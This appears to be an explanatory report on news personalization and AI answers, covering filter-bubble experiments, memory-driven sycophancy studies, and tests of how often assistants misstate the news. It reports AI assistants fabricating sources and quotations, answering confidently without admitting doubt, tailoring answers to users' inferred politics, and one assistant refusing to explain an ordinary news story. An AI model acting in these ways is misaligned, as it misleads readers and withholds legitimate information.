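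N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of topic i in what the reader consumed. Someone who divides their attention equally among four topics gets an N of 4. Someone who gives one topic 70% and three others 10% each gets about 2.6.

On these measures, readers with AI answers consumed 69% more shared information and a wider range of topics. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI search can diversify attention and strengthen common ground at the same time, contrary to the filter-bubble concern. Their supplementary results also show what happens if one counts only the articles readers opened:

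| | Ordinary search | With AI answers: answers and articles | With AI answers: opened articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.676 | 1.144 | 0.685 |
| Readers who got any shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

The gain in breadth almost disappears, and the remaining difference of 0.03 topics is not statistically significant. Answers account for 98% of the increase in shared information, so the conclusion depends on how one counts an answer.

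### What an answer counts for

An answer counted as consumed once the page displayed it, even if the reader never looked at it, and it counted as much as a whole article. The newspaper's figures imply that the average opened article had about 1,200 words and the average answer about 120. If an answer counted for a tenth of an article, shared information would increase by about 8% instead of 69%. If it counted for half, the increase would be 35%.

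Length is an imperfect measure too, because a summary of five articles can contain more information per word than any one of them. Readers with AI answers also spent about a minute longer on search pages over the whole experiment, so many of them presumably read the answers. Lee and colleagues are right that ignoring the answers would miss real reading. The true increase is probably between the article-only figure and the headline figure, but we cannot tell where from clicks and page times.

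The topics of an answer are uncertain too. The main analysis averaged the topics of the articles an answer cited, rather than using the answer's own text. If an answer about a maternity ward cites one article on hospitals, one on the regional budget and one on bus services, it counts as one third about each, even if it never mentions buses. Because an answer can combine five articles, it also tends to look broader than a single article. A check that gave every reader the same number of items does not remove this difference, since two answers may draw on ten articles.

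Breadth increased with every method Lee and colleagues tried, but the size of the gain varied widely. It was 0.97 topics in the main analysis, 0.32 with a second topic model, and 4.22 when the software classified the text of the answers.

The main comparison of breadth also includes only readers with at least two articles or answers, who make up 30% of the control group but 61% of the group with AI answers. The comparison of opened articles covers similar proportions of the two groups, 30% and 31%.

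The measure of common ground has a similar problem. The average similarity between two readers' topics rose from 0.026 to 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a pair counted as 0 if either reader had consumed nothing, and AI answers made such pairs much rarer. When both readers had consumed something, the figures imply a smaller rise, from about 0.070 to 0.086.

Part of the result still holds despite these problems. The articles readers opened shifted slightly towards less popular topics, and the article-only figures show no sign that AI answers narrowed anyone's reading. Random assignment was imperfect, because the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day and the groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the estimates.

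However, the experiment measures topics, not viewpoints. "Abortion & Reproductive Rights" is a single topic, so an answer that presents one side of that debate counts the same as one that presents both. Lee and colleagues warn that answers may favor particular accounts or obscure disagreement. The experiment also varied whether readers got an answer, not how closely the results matched their past behavior, so it does not test personalization in Pariser's sense. If readers who ask the same question get much the same answer, it is unsurprising that they end up with more in common.

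### When readers steer for themselves

One possible remedy for filter bubbles is to let readers correct an algorithm's guesses about what they want. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this with 102 Americans in late 2021. Unlike the two newspaper experiments, their study measured the political range of the recommendations.

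Participants first stated their views on 11 political issues and their interest in each. A recommender then offered them articles one at a time until they had voted 30 up or down, which took about an hour. An article's score depended 40% on a model of the participant's votes and 60% on how well its topic and political leaning matched the participant's profile. Half the participants could also see that profile and move sliders to get, for instance, more articles on taxes or more conservative articles on abortion.

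Each article had a political rating from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). The researchers examined the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each participant, before and after the session. They measured extremeness as the average distance from 0, and diversity as the entropy of the five ratings, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Many participants used the sliders to move towards the center. Average extremeness fell by 0.20 in the group with sliders and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 in the group without them. In the slider group, it fell by about 0.4 among participants whose lists had started out moderately or highly extreme and rose slightly among those whose lists had started out least extreme.

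Political diversity fell in both groups, by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. A list can become more moderate and less diverse at the same time, as three simple cases show:

| Articles in the list | Extremeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All from the center | 0 | 0 |
| Half far left, half far right | 2 | 0.43 |
| Equal shares of all five ratings | 1.2 | 1 |

A reader tired of partisan news may be happy with the first list, but a proponent of deliberative democracy would object that it contains no disagreement. Whether the reader has escaped a filter bubble or chosen a more comfortable one depends on what editors think diversity should achieve.

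The study is some of the more direct evidence that personalized news can narrow viewpoints, but its recommender matched articles to people's politics by design, which an ordinary newspaper's system does not do explicitly. Everyone also had a personalized list, so the algorithm's effect on the narrowing cannot be separated from the effect of the votes. With 51 people in each group, the study could also have missed moderate differences. Still, political diversity also fell when Ghasemian and colleagues reranked YouTube's recommendations by similarity to a person's viewing history.

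Participants were poor judges of how politically diverse their articles were. Those without sliders mostly agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives, but their agreement dropped substantially when the researchers showed them a chart of their articles' political leanings. A publisher therefore cannot find out whether its readers are in a filter bubble just by asking them.

### Does a narrower selection change opinions?

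Most experiments on opinions have used social media or video. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In three of them, participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations took each side. In the slanted version, three took the same side as the video they had just watched, much as a filter bubble would. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which recommendations grow steadily more extreme, by assigning some people to such a sequence.

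The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The survey could detect some change, since the choice of starting video did affect people with moderate views. But a session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the two versions differed by one recommendation in four. Liu, Hu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

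The content of a feed may matter more than its range. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X before the 2024 election for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some participants. In a parallel experiment, it added more such posts.

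After a week of these changes, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, ratings were 2.1 points higher among participants shown fewer hostile posts and 2.5 points lower among those shown more. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American public feeling. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06), but two separate experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

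These results are about hostility rather than filter bubbles, since a feed can be angry or calm whether its posts come from one party or both. The second experiment comes closer to testing a filter bubble because the extra posts matched each participant's own politics, but it cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of anger.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm on 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to the personalized feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows in order of time. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such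 as immigration and crime. The switch had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

People who were already using the algorithm did not change their opinions when they switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so the chronological feed contained those activists' posts too. If an algorithm's influence outlasts its use, switching it off cannot show that it had no influence. This weakens the reassurance many people took from a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which turned the algorithm off and found no effect on political attitudes.

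The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions but weak evidence for filter bubbles. Pariser's theory predicts that the opinions of people with different tastes will grow further apart. In the experiment, the average user's opinions shifted in one direction, and the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news organizations.

### What this means for a news site

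A newspaper's site has few equivalents of YouTube's conspiracy videos or the hostile posts in the *Science* experiment. Social media users also build up lists of accounts to follow, which probably made the effects on X last. A news app that lets readers follow columnists or topics might have a similar effect, but one that only reorders today's articles has less opportunity to do so.

The finding most likely to carry over is that ranking can affect which issues people consider important. If a newspaper's recommender favors crime over health, its readers may come to worry more about crime, even if each article is impartial. A popularity ranking could have the same effect on all readers without personalization.

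The harm also depends on how much of a person's news comes from one source. The football subscriber may hear about the ward from a neighbour or on the radio, in which case the app's narrow selection does little harm, and experiments that measure only what happens inside the app will overestimate it. If the local newspaper is the only outlet that covers the consultation, the subscriber has no such backup and can miss the chance to object. Experiments that measure only political attitudes will miss this harm, because it can happen without the subscriber becoming any more extreme.

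None of the three opinion experiments above focused on whether people knew about a particular local event. A newspaper could test this fairly easily by turning off personalization for a random group of readers and later asking them and the other readers whether they had heard of the consultation.

### The lack of long tests

Filter bubbles are supposed to develop gradually, as each click makes the next selection a little narrower. But the experiments described here lasted from a single session to about seven weeks. Some news tests have run longer. Holzleitner and colleagues describe one at Forbes.com that compared 20 recommendation methods over five months in 2011 and 2012, but its main measure was clicks, not the range of news people saw.

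Five weeks may be long enough for the loop to begin. *Aftenposten* retrained its model every three hours using only the last 21 days of front-page clicks, so by the fourth week, all the model's click data on readers in the personalized group came from the personalized page. If the selection was going to narrow quickly, the narrowing should be visible in the later weeks when each reader is measured separately. Detecting slower changes, such as readers losing interest in politics altogether, would require a test of a year or more, which a publisher could run by keeping a small random group on the standard page.

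### Assistants that remember their users

AI assistants may personalize news differently from recommenders. A recommender chooses among finished articles, so readers on opposite sides of a dispute can still read the same report. An assistant writes a new text for each person and can adapt its emphasis, arguments and wording. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalized models in principle, but warns that they could deepen filter bubbles more than recommenders do, because they also analyze and synthesize information. If everyone's assistant reflects its user's beliefs, people may lose a shared picture of reality.

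ChatGPT's memory stores users' preferences, recurring tasks and facts they ask it to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) points out that this allows personalization based on private conversations as well as the behavioral traces that websites have long collected. Someone may tell a chatbot about a difficult pregnancy that they would never enter in a newspaper's list of interests.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether such information affects political answers. They used three new ChatGPT accounts to compare an invented Republican, an invented Democrat and a user with no stated views. The two partisans never named their party but gave their opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, either in ChatGPT's settings or in conversations that it saved to memory. The researchers then started new chats and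 asked eight questions on other subjects.

The answers varied with the politics that the model could infer. Answers to the Republican mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those to the Democrat mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. However, the study used three accounts and eight questions, too few to show how large or common the effect is, and chatbots vary their answers even for the same user.

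*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used real people's chat histories. The researchers had models explain political topics with and without a participant's history, then asked the participant how closely each explanation reflected their views. Participants rated the two versions differently in about half the comparisons. The explanations moved towards the user's views only when the model could accurately infer those views. The study also found that a memory profile raised models' agreement with users by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout.

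Companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently. Neither study was about news, where the assistant usually searches for articles first and has to base its answer on them. That might limit how far an answer can shift to suit the user, or the assistant might just choose sources that suit the user instead. A resident who has told an assistant about campaigning against the closure could get an answer that opens with the 50-minute drive, while a hospital manager gets one that opens with the vacant posts, and both answers might be accurate.

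Giving everyone the same answer is also risky. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites research in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The paper recommends personalization within limits, with explicit requirements for diversity.

Checking such limits would require comparing the answers that different people get. A newspaper can log every version of its front page, but an assistant's answers appear in private conversations that only the user and the AI company can see. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* therefore relied on data donated by users, and a study of personalized news answers would probably have to do the same.

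## How often do AI summaries and answers get the news wrong?

In the main tests so far, AI assistants gave faulty answers 14% to more than 60% of the time. Much of this range exists because the tests set different tasks and define a fault differently.

### Three tasks

Suppose a resident wants to know when the consultation on the maternity ward ends. A language model could be involved in three ways.

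Someone could give the model the newspaper's article and ask for a summary. The article includes the date, so unless the article is wrong, the model can only make a mistake by departing from it. Publishers' own bullet points and Apple's summaries of news notifications are examples of this kind of summary.

An assistant that answers from web search results has to find the right page and report it faithfully. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, only about 81% of answers are right.

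The model could instead answer using only what it learned in training. If that training ended before the authority announced the consultation, any date the model gives is a guess, and the resident has no page to check it against.

Web search helps less than one might expect, because assistants that can search also attempt more questions. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. False information became more common over the same period.

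The second and third tasks also overlap when an assistant uses its memory to fill gaps in the retrieved pages, and the resident cannot see where it has done so.

### What a good answer requires

Along with their study, the broadcasters published a guide for AI developers and newsrooms, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It sets four requirements for an answer about the news:

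- Accuracy: names, numbers, dates, events and quotations are correct.
- Context: the reader gets the facts and views needed to understand the issue, and a fair idea of how certain they are.
- Opinion and fact: the reader can tell them apart and can see whose opinion it is.
- Sourcing: the answer links to suitable sources for its main claims, and those sources contain the claims.

The toolkit then describes 38 ways in which assistants fail. These examples of the main ones all come from the broadcasters' tests:

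| Failure | Question | Answer | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Is Türkiye in the EU? | ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040" | There is no such article and no official EU policy of that name |
| Infidelity to a source | How did Trump calculate the tariffs? | Gemini described tariffs on "fentanyl-related items" from Canada and Mexico | The White House page it cited presents the tariffs as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking |
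| Outdated facts | Who is the Pope? | Copilot named Francis, then gave the date of his death | Leo XIV was already pope |
| Wrong attribution | What is the Ukraine minerals deal? | ChatGPT attributed the words "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky | A minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had used them, as the cited source shows |
| Opinion given as fact | How did Trump calculate the tariffs? | Copilot stated that the US was matching its trading partners' tariffs | This was the White House's claim, which several economists had refuted |

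Comparing an answer with its source would catch the fentanyl error and the misattributed quotation, but not an answer that accurately repeats an old article. For example, Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2006 when it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

An answer can also mislead even when every number in it is right. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, only 29 of the events had enough data to judge, so the share was 25 of 29, or 86%.

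### The test by 22 broadcasters

Twenty-two public service broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They all used the same 30 core questions, which the EBU and BBC took from real audience searches, and some added their own. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' crawlers lifted the blocks for the test.

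Next, 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to the others. For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's project team then checked whether the evidence supported the "significant issues" ratings.

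Of the answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue, significant or lesser. The table breaks down the significant issues, using the report's raw counts for every row except the first.

| Significant issues | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
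| Accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Accuracy of quotations, in answers that had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Combining the two accuracy rows gives the study's headline figure of 20% for major accuracy issues.

Gemini had by far the worst overall result because of poor sourcing, although it made the fewest general errors of fact. It gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it named a source, often the broadcaster, without a link that supported the attribution. No other assistant made such unsupported attributions in more than 4% of answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 45% to about 34%, and the sourcing figure from 31% to 18%.

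Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. Assistants had the most trouble with changing facts, complicated timelines and disputed claims, which make up most of the news. A different set of 30 questions could easily have produced an average of 30% or 60%.

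### How to read the 45%

The 45% rate of misrepresentation given in the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is too high because it includes answers whose only significant fault was a missing or unsuitable source. Among answers that referred to a broadcaster's own content, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy. A missing source is still a fault, since the reader cannot check the answer, but 20% is the better figure for how often the facts were wrong.

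The wording of the questions may also have raised Gemini's total. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded to requests for NPR sources, for example, by writing "according to NPR" without linking to NPR. Most people do not ask for news this way, so Gemini might have made fewer such claims in normal use.

The journalists who judged the answers work for public service broadcasters, which compete with assistants for audiences, and the study's foreword calls on regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevented bias against a particular company but not against assistants in general. Some of the criticisms also concern small differences in meaning. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" where the source had suggested a lack of "preparation", and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered this a very relevant nuance. The project teams'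 checks would have removed some unjustified complaints. However, the study doesn't report how often two journalists agreed on a rating, and the editors who rated stories for the EBU's Public Service Algorithm often disagreed.

The study also has no human baseline, because the same journalists did not apply the same criteria to the broadcasters' own articles with the names removed. News organizations also make mistakes, as the EBU and BBC acknowledge, although they have procedures for correcting them.

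Other features of the test made it easier than ordinary use. The assistants could access sites that usually block them. Nobody picked questions to trip them up, and few questions were about breaking news because the organizers had to settle them well in advance.

The main reason not to quote 45% as today's rate is its age. At the time, the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released far more capable models. The EBU said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

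### The BBC's first round

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024. It gave them access to its website, asked them to use BBC articles where possible, and had journalists with expertise in each topic review the answers (Owen, 2025). The reviewers found significant issues in 51% of answers. Nine in ten answers had at least one issue, and the share with significant issues ranged from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini (Tobitt, 2025). Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not exist (Advanced Television, 2025).

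To see whether assistants had improved, the EBU and BBC compared 362 answers from the first round with the BBC's 237 answers from the second.

| Significant issues, BBC answers only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall of 14 points is too large to be chance. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 points. The six-point fall in accuracy problems is less certain, because a difference of that size could arise by chance in samples of this size. Accuracy improved only for Copilot and Gemini, whose rate of accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, and not for ChatGPT or Perplexity.

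The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress. But the second set of questions was probably easier because it had fewer developing stories.

### Finding the source of a quotation

In an earlier, narrower test in February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

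Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, reported that the AI search tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited links that led to error pages.

These figures are not error rates for news answers, because few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation and the researchers ran each query only once. The test is more useful as evidence of how confidently chatbots answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 excerpts but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered.

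The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers than their free counterparts and also more wrong ones. Both numbers can rise when a tool declines fewer questions. A company that reports only the number of right answers can therefore present a tool that makes more errors as an improvement.

### Why assistants rarely admit doubt

In the 22-broadcaster study, assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions. To explain this, the EBU and BBC cite OpenAI researchers, who say that the usual training and testing methods reward models more for guessing than for admitting uncertainty.

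Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting doubt earns nothing, so it always pays to guess. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing pays only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. An editor would presumably want a higher c for a consultation's closing date than for the background to the dispute.

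More refusals would not always serve readers, however. Copilot declined to explain the Frosta case, one of Norway's biggest news stories, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. The topic of abuse may have triggered a safety rule.

### Newer models and the US midterms

Several groups tested assistants before the US elections of November 2026, mostly on questions about voting. These questions are hard to answer from the web. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that the rules differ by state, and often by county, and can change between elections. A page that was right in 2024 may now give the wrong deadline.

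The largest of these tests, carried out by the consultancy Dewey Digital for a nonprofit, covered 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report large differences between the platforms and between questions in English and Spanish. The answers contained about 1.57 million citations, roughly ten each, so a lack of links evidently does not explain the inaccuracies.

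According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), 14% of the answers chatbots gave in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every platform supplied the same number of answers, the other four platforms must have averaged about 7%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

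Other tests produced higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. This definition of failure is broader, since an incomplete answer may contain nothing false.

Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on many news topics. The company has a commercial interest because it builds automated judges of AI answers. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure has the same weakness as the broadcasters' 45%, because it counts matters of editorial judgment together with false statements. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, hoped the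 study would push AI companies to take news as seriously as mathematics and coding, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

### What has improved

AI assistants now avoid some of the obvious errors that earlier models made, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI, with one of the Google accounts having a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. The center calls technically accurate answers "a key improvement", but found that the assistants often relied on crowdsourced websites, left out information voters needed and did not consistently direct them to their state's official election site.

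Between the BBC's two rounds, assistants became much better at separating opinion from fact, and the number of answers with no direct links fell from 25 to one.

Many of the remaining faults come from the assistant's choice of pages rather than its writing. A more fluent or capable model helps little if it reads last year's rules, and giving it a source that someone keeps up to date should help more. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now uses US voting information from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles it with state and local officials and monitors it for changes. A local newspaper could in principle maintain a similar source for consultations and council meetings, but few news subjects have an official list of right answers.

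### Scoring faithfulness claim by claim

All these tests judge whole answers. Researchers who study summaries often use a finer measure. A person or a model splits the summary into short claims, each of which can be true or false by itself, and compares every claim with the source text. The faithfulness score is then

F = (number of claims the source supports) / (total number of claims)

Suppose a model summarizes the ward story in one sentence: "The health authority will close the maternity ward after a three-month consultation because 11 of its 20 midwife posts are vacant."

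| Claim | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|
| The authority will close the ward | No, it has only proposed the closure |
| The consultation lasts three months | Yes |
| The ward has 20 midwife posts | Yes |
| 11 of the posts are vacant | No, the authority's records show seven vacancies |
| The authority gives the vacancies as its reason | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. An editor can see exactly which words to change.

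The score depends partly on how the checker splits the sentence. If "11 of its 20 midwife posts are vacant" counts as one claim, the score for the same text becomes 2/4, or 50%. Every claim also has the same weight, although the error "will close" does far more harm than a wrong number of posts would. The score also doesn't account for omissions, so a summary that contains only "The consultation lasts three months" gets 100%.

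### Why small error rates add up

A high score per claim can still leave many faulty summaries. If a summary has n claims and each is right with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that it contains at least one error is

1 − rⁿ

With ten claims that are each 99% reliable, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

| Reliability of each claim | 3 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
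| 98% | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

A newspaper that publishes 100 ten-claim summaries a day would need each claim to have a 99.9% chance of being correct to average about one faulty summary a day. Shorter summaries are less likely to contain an error because they make fewer claims, but they also leave out more.

In practice, errors are not independent. A model that mistakes a proposal for a decision may get three claims wrong in the same summary, so the same number of errors affects fewer summaries. If every summary has ten claims and 1% of all claims are wrong, the share of summaries with an error is between 1% and 10%. It is 1% if every claim in the faulty summaries is wrong, and 10% if no summary has more than one error.

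The formula also helps reconcile figures that seem to conflict. If each answer in the broadcasters' study contained 20 claims, an error in one answer out of five would imply that about 98.9% of the claims were right. An AI company could then truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for the same product that a broadcaster truthfully describes as wrong a fifth of the time.

When a model checks claims for errors, its own mistakes matter most if real errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 claims are wrong, a checker that catches 90% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones will flag 90 real errors and 198 correct claims. The measured error rate will be 2.9% instead of the true 1%, and more than two thirds of the flags will be false alarms. As the models being tested improve, a faithfulness benchmark needs an ever more accurate checker, or its scores will mostly reflect the checker's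 mistakes.

### What errors do to readers

Readers have little chance to notice errors. Journalists in the 22-broadcaster study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. In US research cited by the EBU and BBC, only 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

Many people see no need to check AI summaries. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The tone of the answers probably encourages this trust. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found ChatGPT's long, well-structured answers convincing on first reading and noticed the factual errors only on closer inspection.

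A news organization can lose trust because of errors in AI summaries of its work. In the BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Respondents also blamed the AI company, but many thought a news organization should protect how others represent its work. The question was hypothetical, however, and people may react less strongly to a real error or never learn of it. Still, Sweden's SVT had reason to worry when Gemini listed it among the "critics" of Viktor Orbán, because its readers expect it to report such criticism without joining in.

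In the EBU's press release, its deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, argues that people who do not know what to trust end up trusting nothing, which can deter them from taking part in democracy. The study assessed AI answers but not how readers respond to them, so it cannot test this claim. Its findings fit the opposite worry at least as well, that people will trust wrong answers too much.

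The harm from an error also depends on what the person does next. Getting Elon Musk's birthplace wrong does little harm. But if an assistant wrongly tells the resident that the ward consultation closed last month, the resident has no reason to open the newspaper's article or write to the authority, and may not learn the real deadline until it has passed.

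## Do summaries keep the range of viewpoints in the reporting?

A summary that passes every factual check can still take sides, because it leaves out most of the article. Suppose the local newspaper publishes this 120-word report:

> The health authority defended its proposal to close the town's maternity ward at a public meeting on Tuesday. Its chief executive said the ward could not recruit enough midwives to be safe. An obstetrician who advises the authority said larger units handle emergencies better. Campaigners said the 50-minute drive to the next hospital was the greater danger. Two of the ward's midwives said the authority had not advertised a post since March. The authority confirmed this and said it had paused recruitment until the consultation ends on 30 June. A woman who is due in August and has no car asked how she would get to hospital at night, and the authority said it had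 no transport plan.

One model writes Summary A:

> The town's maternity ward cannot recruit enough midwives to be safe, the health authority told a public meeting. The meeting also heard that larger units handle emergencies better. Campaigners complained about the drive to the next hospital.

Another writes Summary B:

> The health authority admitted at a public meeting that it has not advertised for midwives since March, although it says the town's maternity ward cannot recruit enough of them to be safe. It has no transport plan. Campaigners warned that the 50-minute drive to the next hospital was the greater danger.

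The report supports every claim in both summaries, but A shows the authority coping with a shortage, while in B it seems to have caused one. Most of this difference comes from omissions. A leaves out the pause in recruitment, while B leaves out the authority's reason for the pause and the argument for larger units. B also opens with a fact that comes halfway through the report. Campaigners "complain" in A and "warn" in B, and B changes "confirmed" to "admitted", which implies wrongdoing. In A, "the meeting also heard" hides that the speaker advises the authority.

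Such choices can affect readers' opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' political views, even when the facts were accurate and the questions neutral.

### Counting each side's points

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes inclusion bias, systematically leaving out certain groups, from inventing or misattributing what they said. A faithfulness score detects only invented or misattributed statements. To detect inclusion bias, evaluators can list each side's points in the source and count how many appear in the summary.

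The report contains three points for the authority: the shortage, the advantage of larger units and the reason for the pause. It contains four for the critics: the drive, the missing job adverts, the difficulty for women without cars and the lack of a transport plan.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, turned this idea into a formula, although their software matches words or meanings instead of counting points. Let p(v) be group v's share of the source and q(v) its share of the summary. The summary is unfair if, for any group,

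q(v) < τ · p(v)

where τ is a tolerance, usually 0.8. The average shortfall across r groups is

U = (1/r) · Σᵥ max(0, p(v) − q(v))

Under "ratio fairness", the summary should match the source. Under "equal fairness", every group should get the same share, so 1/r replaces p(v).

| | Report | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority's points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Critics' points | 4 | 1 | 3 |
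| Critics' share | 57% | 33% | 75% |
| Shortfall from the report's own mix | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Shortfall from equal shares | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Both summaries fail the test at 0.8. A is worse when measured against the report's mix, and B is worse when measured against equal shares.

Other studies use software to rate the tone or political slant of the source and the summary, then compare the two ratings. This can detect a word such as "admitted", but it may not detect that the summary left out an obstetrician's view.

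### Early tests of coverage

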